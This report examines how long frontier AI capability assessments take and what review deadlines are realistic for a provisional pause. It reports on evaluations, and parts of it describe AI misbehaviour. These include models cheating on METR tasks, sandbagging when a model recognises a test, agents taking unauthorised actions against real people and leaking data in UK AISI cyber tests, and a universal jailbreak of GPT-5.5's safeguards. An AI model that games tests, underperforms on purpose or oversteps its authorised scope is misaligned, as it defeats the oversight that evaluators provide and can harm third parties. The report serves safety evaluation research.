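# How long it takes to assess a frontier AI model, and what review deadlines are realistic for a provisional pause

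## What a capability assessment has to show before a pause is confirmed or lifted

A provisional pause is a temporary halt to the training or use of an AI model. A company, a regulator or an international body orders it on preliminary evidence that the model has a dangerous capability, and it lasts until reviewers confirm or lift it. The review deadline is the date by which they must decide. These pauses apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The dangerous capabilities are mainly skill in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry, and autonomous AI research.

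When someone flags a model, work on it stops and reviewers have a fixed number of days to decide whether to confirm or lift the pause. How many days they need depends on what they have to show. One good demonstration of the capability in question can be enough to confirm the pause, but lifting it requires an argument that no such demonstration is possible.

No international body has yet reviewed a pause of this kind. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which government institutes would test large models during development, and states would halt any model that the institutes judged an unacceptable risk. Organisations that could do the testing already exist, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, and METR, a US non-profit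 that measures how well models work autonomously.

The nearest real case is a company that paused some of its own work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, its then-unreleased model. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did reach that level. The testing between the two announcements gives a fair picture of what a pause review would involve.

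### The parts of an assessment

A capability assessment tests what a model can do. The quickest part is the automated test suite, a fixed set of tasks that software grades, often using a second language model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a common format, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model gets a set of tools and must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. METR expresses its results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

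Test suites are fast because they are written in advance, but a model trained on the questions will score too high, which testers call contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to write attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that automation also tempts testers to measure whatever a machine can grade. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends using automated tests as a baseline or a screening tool alongside human review.

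Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, software around the model (scaffolding), extra computing or further training. It can greatly change a result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. The model at first exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws, a common type of memory error. With different scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

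In expert red-teaming, specialists try by hand to make a model behave dangerously or to defeat its safeguards. Experts at UK AISI either follow a set scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or start from an open goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. This takes so much work that they usually run each scenario only once.

An uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who don't, to test whether the model makes people better at a dangerous or related task. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a blog post on AI and biology, cites a study by Hong and colleagues that measured how much mid-2025 language models helped novices in biology.

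All of these methods test for harm indirectly. Testers can't let an amateur build a bioweapon to see whether the model helps, so they use substitutes such as a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen, the example in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They must always infer from the exam results whether the model could help someone build the weapon. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the test settings.

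### Which clock is running

Reports on model testing give durations freely and seldom make clear what they timed. At least five clocks are in use.

| Clock | Starts | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation before access | First work on the tests, baselines and report plan | First day with the model |
| Lead time before release | The developer's notice to the evaluator | The planned launch |
| Access window | First day with the model | Last day with the model |
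| Working time | Counts only the hours or days that people spend testing and analysing | |
| Analysis and write-up | The last test run | The finished report |

The reported length of an assessment therefore depends on what is counted. UK AISI says the tests in its lightest tier take a few days, and the whole exercise, including quality checks and reporting, takes one to two weeks. Neither figure includes preparation. The institute designs its experiments, reviews them and drafts the form of the results before it starts to set up the model, so that it can begin at once. Reviewers responding to an unexpected alarm can start that quickly only if someone has already built the right tests, and OpenAI's trouble with ExploitBench suggests that a ready-made test may need replacing halfway through.

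Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Testing has to fit within that period, so the length of the notice is not a measure of how long the testing takes.

Weekends also reduce the testing time within a deadline. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had Astra for four business days (six calendar days, according to NPR). It had access to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026, which is eight calendar days counting both ends, six of them weekdays. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as a minimum for most model evaluations. That is 28 calendar days, or more if there is a public holiday. A legal deadline of 28 days would allow 20 business days of testing only if reviewers had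 the model on the first morning and needed no time afterwards to write up their results.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as one of three separate conditions of an assessment, alongside how much access evaluators have to the model and how much the developer tells them about it. Evaluators may well learn more from a week with an unfiltered model and the developer's own test results than from a month of prompting a version that refuses to discuss viruses.

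### Why lifting is harder than confirming

If reviewers see the flagged model break into a well-defended system and a second team repeats the result, they have shown that the model has that capability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but testers cannot infer an upper bound from a failure because they have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the model's full abilities.

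OpenAI saw successes of this kind with Astra. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that escaped the sandbox meant to contain web pages and ran commands on the host computer. On the rebuilt benchmark, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could hardly have memorised.

A demonstration confirms a capability, but the threshold for a pause may require more. OpenAI's Critical level describes a model that can, without human intervention, develop working exploits for unknown flaws in *many* hardened real-world systems, or one that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. An exploit in one browser doesn't show that a model can do the same across many systems. OpenAI reached its verdict by considering the benchmarks and expert tests together, which requires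 judgement and takes longer than watching one exploit run. Confirmation would be quicker if a single reproducible result were enough to meet the threshold.

To lift a pause, reviewers have to argue that a model is safe because it failed tests of dangerous capabilities. Such failures need supporting evidence, because even an accurate score can mislead. Anyone who had cleared GPT-4 Turbo on its 5% score would have badly underestimated the model. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) requires that the tests cover every capability that could lead to harm in the given setting, or that poor results on the existing tests strongly predict poor results on the missing ones. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds a large margin of safety, since somebody may later build scaffolding that makes the model more capable than it was when tested. A frontier model that scores just below the threshold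 has almost no such margin, unlike GPT-2, an early and much weaker language model.

Testers also have to search as hard as the people the reviewers are worried about would. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state. The standard is higher still if the worry is a model acting on its own, because the model could use abilities that no tester managed to elicit. It might also recognise the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and underperform on purpose. How much each further failed attempt reassures reviewers depends partly on statistics and partly on how hard the testers tried.

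Comparing a flagged model with an older one can take less work than assessing it from scratch. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes assessments in which a developer checks whether a new model scores consistently lower than an older one that it already considered safe enough to release. If the flagged model is weaker in every area than one the public has used for months, there is little reason to keep it switched off. Comparison is less often useful for the models most likely to trigger a pause, because they are more capable than any earlier model.

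Taken strictly, Barnett and Thiergart's position means that testing alone could never lift a pause. A workable review therefore has to accept something less than proof, such as a finding that a serious effort, of a kind stated in advance, did not detect the capability. Even this standard is demanding, because UK AISI considers the science too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe, and lifting a pause is close to certification. Stating the terms in advance would also be new. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' published reports on chemical and biological tests and found none that specified concretely what would falsify its conclusion about the model's capability.

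*Five Things (June 5, 2026)* argues that in biology, a missed danger does vastly more harm than a false alarm. That favours leaving a pause in place while the evidence is unclear. But a provisional pause becomes a ban if nobody can ever show that an alarm was false.

### When the alarm was a mistake

Showing that the original evidence was wrong is the one way reviewers can lift a pause without proving that the model lacks the capability in question. For example, the pause may rest on a single high score that came from leaked answers, a faulty grader, or testers who tuned their prompts on the same tasks they later used for the measurement. Finding such an error removes the specific reason for the pause, but it doesn't show that the model is safe.

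OpenAI's rebuilt benchmark in effect tested whether Astra could be cleared this way. The suspicion remained, because the model also did far better than its predecessor on the newer flaws.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring scheme for training runs in which a suspected breach of a critical security boundary sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Because these alerts concern a model's behaviour in a particular run, the 30-minute limit is no guide to how long a capability review should take. But the same burden of proof applies to capability reviews too. Whoever wants to continue has to show that the alarm was mistaken, which is a far smaller task than proving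 the model harmless.

### Pre-release testing is a proxy

Most evidence on how long assessments take comes from pre-launch tests, which are meant to determine whether a nearly finished product, with its safeguards on, is fit to release. A pause review may concern a model that is still in training, with no launch date or finished safeguards.

Before a launch, the useful checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) are the late ones. SecureBio asks for versions as close as possible to the product, along with versions without safety training that reveal the model's underlying ability. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for the representative launch candidate. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change significantly during the 20 business days before release, so evaluators may have tested a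 model that differs from the one released. UK AISI has nevertheless considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models, but acknowledges that nobody has settled how similar a proxy must be to the final model.

A pause on training removes part of this problem, because the model stops changing and reviewers can test the very checkpoint that raised the alarm. A dangerous result on that checkpoint is a good reason to confirm the pause. Lifting it is harder to justify, because a clean result covers only that checkpoint, and further training will produce a model that reviewers can't yet test. Developers try to manage this with safety buffers, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes as tests meant to give warning some amount of computing, or some number of months, before a model reaches the dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart object that the warning signs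 may not appear before the danger does. If they are right, a decision to lift the pause should at least set the point in training when the next test is due, much as *International Agreements on AI Safety* would have institutes approve the intervals between evaluations.

Pre-release testing windows reflect the access developers granted, which may differ from what testers needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. A four-day test shows that evaluators can produce a report from four days of access, but not that four days was enough. SecureBio discloses its access window and states publicly when it considers its access insufficient, which is more helpful for judging this than the dates alone. An official review with the power to demand full access might work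 faster than these evaluators could. But its decision would have greater consequences and might require more checking, and nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

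## How long testers have had with frontier models since 2023

Information on how long outsiders had with frontier models is scattered across system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models) and evaluators' own write-ups, many of which omit the dates. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the Substack writer miclchen had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 do most of the research, then spot-checked and corrected the result. Nearly every figure comes with a quotation, but miclchen tells readers to check the originals if they need to be sure. Three entries match the originals: OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5. For the other figures from the list, this report relies on the quotations.

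OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 doesn't say how long testers had access to the model. The commonly cited figure of six months comes from a Financial Times report of April 2025, which The Decoder summarised in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some newer documents also omit this information. METR (2026) lists the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI supplied, but not when access began or ended. OpenAI's system card for the same model summarises the work of five outside organisations and gives no duration for any of them.

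In the table, a dash marks a figure that the source doesn't give.

| Model | Released | Tester | Access window | Working time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI staff and outsiders | About six months | – | Financial Times, via The Decoder |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside groups, unnamed | "A number of weeks" | – | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | Early March to late June 2024, about ten weeks of it before launch | – | miclchen |
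| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | METR | 12 days | – | miclchen |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | – | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | – | Mostly one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | OpenAI; miclchen |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July, four weeks before release | Three weeks | miclchen |
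| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | From 22 September; under a week | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – | miclchen |
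| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 2–9 April, 8 days | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | – | – | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days | – | SecureBio |

Outside testers probably had GPT-4 for six months at most. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, and Windows Central reports a testing period of "up to" six months, so some testers must have joined late. Testers found dangerous capabilities two months in.

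Outside red-teamers had snapshots of GPT-4o about ten weeks before its launch. But according to Windows Central, a 2024 report described a rushed release in which OpenAI's own safety team had little time and the company sent out launch party invitations before the team had run its tests. Both accounts can be true, because the red-teamers were probing unfinished versions over a long period, while the safety team had to reach a verdict on the model OpenAI was about to ship. A pause review seems closer to the safety team's task.

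OpenAI reports that METR worked on o3 for 15 days, while METR's report, as quoted by miclchen, gives the time as "only three weeks". These may well be the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it excluded weekends. If it included them, METR's figure is about 40% longer than OpenAI's. METR was testing earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini.

Since September 2024, nearly all testing windows longer than eight days have gone to METR for work on OpenAI's models. The exceptions in miclchen's list are two red teams that tested GPT-5. One spent two weeks on prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), and the other, more than 70 experts from Microsoft, spent "several weeks". Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its team was not really an outside evaluator.

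In the recent record, METR had the most time with GPT-5. If it kept its access until the day before release, it had exactly 20 weekdays from 10 July, which would just meet the minimum in the EU's code of practice. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Transformer, in *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, that increased access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models. Because METR also had unusually good access to GPT-5, the value of the extra weeks can't be separated from the value of the extra information on this record.

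### How a window gets used up

METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the best public account of what happens during an access window. METR received the first checkpoint on Tuesday 4 November 2025. On the 5th it got a version with visible reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model's training. It received a second checkpoint on the 7th and answers to the most critical questions on the 10th. On the 11th METR learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th.

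All the results in the published report date from after the bug notice, except those that METR labels as coming from an early checkpoint. METR therefore had about two days to collect the main results for its draft and at most a week for the final version, which METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates to 19 November. The statement that the evaluation "took place over two weeks" leaves out these shorter periods.

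The first eight days were still useful. METR's staff read through many of the early checkpoint's failed runs and found that some tasks were broken. This let them later repeat the analysis without seven problem tasks, and the model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Reviewers of a paused model could get the same head start if they had already tested an earlier checkpoint from the same training run.

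Analysis took up part of the window too. An automated monitor checked 385 runs and flagged 27 for possible cheating. People reviewed those 27 and confirmed cheating in 14. Scoring the 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Skipping this review would have saved time but overstated the time horizon by more than a third.

Some checks were incomplete when the evaluation ended. METR tried two other kinds of scaffolding, but for infrastructure reasons it couldn't run them on the same set of tasks as its main test. It looked at the model's visible reasoning in only 81 transcripts, and hoped to cover all of its main runs in future evaluations.

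Limits on computing can also shorten a testing window. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) describes researchers who share a single connection to a model with other testers and soon hit its usage cap. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a task, so its 385 runs could have used about 12 billion tokens in total. When the connection is the bottleneck, halving its speed doubles the time such a batch takes, so a tester with a week of slow access may get only half a week's work done.

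UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got past the model's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration fault, and OpenAI acknowledges that UK AISI could not verify the final set-up. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the release was safe. OpenAI answered that its own outside red-teaming campaigns had tested the launch configuration, and that it blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified.

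Finding the weakness took less than a day in this case, but nobody outside the company's own programme managed to confirm the fix before launch. Reviewers who plan to lift a pause because the developer has fixed a problem would need to allow time to confirm the fix.

### Whether the windows have shrunk

The best-known claim that testers have had less time comes from a Financial Times report of 11 April 2025. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), attributes the claim to eight people familiar with OpenAI's models. According to TechBriefly (2025), they were staff or outside testers who had "just days" for evaluations that they said would normally take several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some had less than a week. These articles all retell one report, so they count as a single piece of evidence. Eight is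 a decent number of witnesses, but they are anonymous, and none of the summaries specifies how long testers had for any particular test.

Their complaint was about more than time. OpenAI had committed to specialised misuse tests, such as whether a model could help develop a biological weapon, which require custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models. This kind of fine-tuning is a form of elicitation, so its results are some of the most useful evidence for deciding whether to lift a pause. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to the efficiency of automated tests. Automation is a fair explanation for faster testing but a weaker one for leaving out a fine-tuning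 experiment.

The o3 system card, released with the model a few days later, reports that METR had 15 days, much longer than the "less than a week" that some testers described but much shorter than six months. It also names Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), the cybersecurity firm Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes, but gives no durations for them. Some of the eight people may have worked at these organizations or inside OpenAI. Testers evidently had different amounts of time with the same model, so an average would be misleading.

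Testing time fell from months to days if GPT-4 is the starting point, but that comparison depends on a single model. METR's time with OpenAI's models then grew from 6 days with o1-preview to 7 with GPT-4.5, two or three weeks with o3 and four weeks with GPT-5, before falling to about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The last review was shorter because METR mainly needed to determine whether the model was more than a small step beyond GPT-5, which METR had already assessed at length.

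By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The table roughly fits this, since every 2026 window is eight days or shorter, while the second half of 2025 includes one of four weeks and one of about two weeks. But the long 2025 windows were METR's, and the short 2026 ones belong to UK AISI, CAISI and SecureBio. METR's time with GPT-5.6 Sol would have been the natural comparison, but its length isn't public. The table does allow a direct comparison for government testers of Anthropic's models. UK AISI went from 8 days with Opus 4.5 to 3 working days with Opus 4.6, while CAISI had one week both times.

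Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short testing windows to the same imbalance of power that Kokotajlo described. He told Axios that companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, objects to the timing of the tests. He thinks a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests, so some evaluators want outside testing to start then. Earlier testing would also help with pause reviews, because testers would already know the model when someone raised an alarm.

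### Government testers

CAISI has probably tested more unreleased American models than its public record shows. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the centre since 2024, renegotiated their deals around the same time. All five companies take part voluntarily, and the centre has no permanent basis in law.

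Under these agreements, CAISI can test models in classified settings, and the companies also supply versions with weaker guardrails, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. miclchen's list gives a CAISI testing window for only two models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and both windows were one week. These two cases are too few to show how long CAISI usually needs, especially since they involve the same company within three months of each other, and no public source shows how long the other evaluations took.

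The GPT-5.5 system card, for example, summarizes CAISI's findings in a few sentences and doesn't disclose how long CAISI needed to reach them. OpenAI gave CAISI a representative launch version of the model and another that refused fewer requests, for tests in biology and cyber attack. The card reports no broad increase in dangerous biological capability over an unrestricted version of GPT-5, and a marginal increase in cyber skills over an earlier coding model.

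UK AISI's access looks less secure than it did a year ago. Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which draws on the Financial Times. Only selected US organisations could use the model at that point, but that alone doesn't explain the decision, because UK AISI got to test the previous version, Mythos 5, under similar restrictions. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by models in its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Ticong doesn't claim that the report caused the refusal, which neither side has explained.

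British testers had zero days with Mythos 5.1 before its release. A list of access windows wouldn't naturally include this case, although having no access is the most severe restriction.

The British institute may also know Anthropic's models better than its short testing windows suggest. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. A team that has spent months on related models can do more in three working days than a team that has never seen one. Reviewers from a newly founded international body would lack that experience.

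### What developers disclose about their own testing

Developers test their models for longer than outsiders do, but they seldom publish dates. OpenAI tends to report effort instead. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used over 700,000 GPU hours, measured in hours on a standard AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This would take 29 days on 1,000 such chips and less than three days on 10,000, so readers can infer almost nothing from the figure about how long the search took. The figure also covers work on safeguards rather than tests of what the model can do. OpenAI continued testing during the preview period, after some customers already had the model.

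The length of individual tests gives a better idea of the minimum time an assessment takes. In ExploitGym, one of the cyber benchmarks for GPT-5.6 Sol, each attempt to turn a known flaw into a working attack could last up to two hours in one setting and six in another. A test of how well the model can improve a smaller model gave it five hours per task. These attempts can run side by side, so with enough machines a suite of hundreds takes little longer than its slowest task. In VulnLMP, the test OpenAI uses to rule out its Critical cyber level, the model searches widely used software for unknown flaws. OpenAI describes campaigns that lasted several days while people or software supervised and redirected them. More machines would allow more campaigns at once, but each would still take days.

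Developers have also published how long two other activities took. Anthropic ran a one-week live bug bounty for Claude Opus 4.8, in which outsiders tried to hijack the model through prompt injection. For gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible and then asked outside experts to review the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls this a "multi-week" process. It took weeks even though the reviewers only read results, recommended changes and waited for OpenAI to respond. They didn't repeat the experiments, which needed equipment that few organisations outside the big laboratories have. A pause review that relied on the developer's own evidence might therefore save less time than its designers hoped.

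The clearest internal timeline is still the one for Astra. OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first warning to its conclusion, even though it had complete access to its own model and strong reasons to hurry.

### Time given and time needed

These windows show how much time testers were given, not how much they needed. Testers skip the work they don't have time for, and outsiders rarely learn what was skipped. After six days with o1-preview, METR found no capabilities beyond those of the best public models but could not confidently put an upper bound on what the model could do. METR did not say in its published summary whether another month would have been enough to do so.

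Reports published after a launch give a rough idea of what happens without that deadline. METR's report on GPT-4o is dated 7 August 2024, twelve weeks after the model's release, and its report on Claude 3.7 is dated 4 April 2025, over a month after release. But most of the work on Claude 3.7 took one week. The rest of the delay could have been analysis, writing, other projects or waiting for approval, so a late report doesn't prove that the testing itself needed longer.

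Gaps in the record make it even less representative. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of them involving a partnership with the developer. miclchen has durations for six of those 12, and two of the other six are about models newer than any on miclchen's list. METR's list includes no Google models, and the only Google figure in the table is the vague "number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Testing periods too short to produce a finding may also be less well documented. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6, and the system card doesn't say how long Apollo had the model.

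Contracts may partly explain why testing times go unreported. OpenAI's outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements. Under the excerpts OpenAI has published, the agreement's own terms are confidential, and testers need written approval before publishing anything about an unreleased model. A tester might need permission even to say how many days it had. METR did publish its day-by-day log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under such an arrangement, and says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, so the rules don't prevent disclosure when both sides want it.

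It's hard to say whether the missing cases would make the typical testing window longer or shorter. Companies have a reason to publicise generous windows, which would make the published ones too long on average, but evaluators who feel rushed have a reason to publicise short ones. The windows for CAISI's classified work could be any length, and with more than 40 evaluations, that work could outweigh everything in the table.

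## The case for a review of days

No developer or government institute appears to have proposed a deadline of under two weeks for reviewing a pause, but their practice implies that days are enough. Developers give outside testers a few days and then launch, and government institutes have reported serious findings within about a week of starting.

OpenAI came closest to openly defending short tests when it replied to the Financial Times report of April 2025. According to Windows Central, OpenAI said that automating some tests had let it spend less time on them. A former technical employee objected that testers were seeing checkpoints instead of the final model. OpenAI answered that the two were nearly identical, according to The Decoder.

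OpenAI was defending a launch schedule, though, and never claimed that a few days of automated tests could clear a model already under suspicion. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, combines automated tests with deeper assessments by experts, according to Business Standard. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that developers share models with a new standards body up to 30 days before release. Under this proposal a review could take only days, but Hassabis plans for a longer one.

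### Ready-made tests and fewer runs

The best argument for a short deadline is that most of the slow work can happen before anyone raises an alarm. UK AISI already has simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, for its cyber tests. One of them, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute has tested many models on it, so it can immediately compare a new model's result with the others.

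Reviewers may also need fewer runs than they plan. Testers usually decide in advance how many tasks to set and how often to repeat each one, then keep going even when the answer is already clear. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool, optstop, that tracks the range in which a model's true score probably lies. It stops a group of runs once that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing, and otherwise completes the planned runs. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, describes a representative evaluation of 200 questions with ten repeats each, or 2,000 runs. Across nine settings, optstop cut 57% to 97% of the runs, leaving between 60 and 860, and reached equivalent overall conclusions.

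A pause review would probably save less. UK AISI tried the tool on public benchmarks such as maths problems, science questions and writing tasks, and it says that leaner designs have fewer runs to cut. Testers typically give a model only ten attempts at The Last Ones. If those attempts run at the same time, dropping some saves computing but hardly any calendar time. The tool would save reviewers the most days if they shared a slow connection to the model and had to queue their runs.

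UK AISI has also found that tests with fixed computing budgets can systematically underestimate what models can do, especially newer ones, and some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. Automation makes each test faster, but testers may have to use some of the time saved to let models run for longer.

### What each extra day costs

A long review is also expensive for the developer. The large developers have not published estimates of what an idle training day costs, but a rough figure can be calculated. If a run uses 100,000 chips and each would rent for $2 an hour, an idle day costs $4.8 million. A seven-day review would then cost about $34 million and a 60-day review $288 million. These prices are assumed, and the real loss could be much smaller if the developer can move the chips to other work during the review, or larger if a rival catches up in the meantime.

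The length of a review also affects safety, because it influences how readily anyone orders a pause. Suppose nine out of ten alarms are false. With 60-day reviews, developers would lose 540 days to false alarms for every real danger found, compared with 63 days if each review took a week. If reviews took 60 days, an authority would probably wait for stronger evidence before ordering a pause, and a developer's staff would have more reason to keep quiet about a worrying result. Short reviews make it practical to act on preliminary evidence, which is the purpose of a provisional pause.

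This argument works only if the short review catches the dangerous model, because the days saved are worth very little if the review clears that model along with the nine harmless ones.

### Fast findings in July 2026

UK AISI's test runs of late July 2026 show how quickly a prepared team can produce a serious finding. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran seven models 122 times in total to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of the 28th, and the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

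Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all the runs, with software scanning the transcripts and experts reading them. They found that in 10 runs, agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Stratfor's *Cyber* (2026) dates the institute's blog post and technical report to 4 August. The whole process took 11 calendar days, counting the first and last, and only a week passed between the alert and publication.

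A reviewer who had to decide whether something dangerous had happened could have confirmed a pause on the first day. But UK AISI was investigating an incident, which is easier to do quickly than assessing capabilities. It had a complete record of 122 runs and needed to establish what the agents had done in them, not search for abilities the models had never shown.

The institute also could not say how likely the behaviour was in other settings, or when the agents understood that their targets were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt had wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. UK AISI published its investigation of why one of the models behaved this way on 23 October, 87 days after the alert. Staff surely did other work during that time, so the gap doesn't show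 how long the analysis took. Still, reviewers deciding whether to lift a pause would have wanted those answers, and they weren't available in August.

A joint test by UK AISI and CAISI the same month is closer to a pause review. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights (the files that let anyone run and modify a model) by 27 July. Nobody could withdraw the weights once they were public, so an early warning was more useful than a complete one that came later. The institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Unless Moonshot had given them early access, they tested the model and wrote the report in a week.

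The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The model also completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which the institutes took as evidence that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. But it was well behind the leading American models. On the 41 tasks in this version of ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

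The institutes had to be selective to work this quickly. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. They updated the page on 12 August, so some details may date from after the first week. UK AISI planned to run its usual cyber tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were released. For comparison, CAISI (2026) finished its full assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July, 22 days after that model's release.

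At least one of the quick findings has independent support. The institutes ranked Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2, and *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, also found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable in long cyber attacks than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before.

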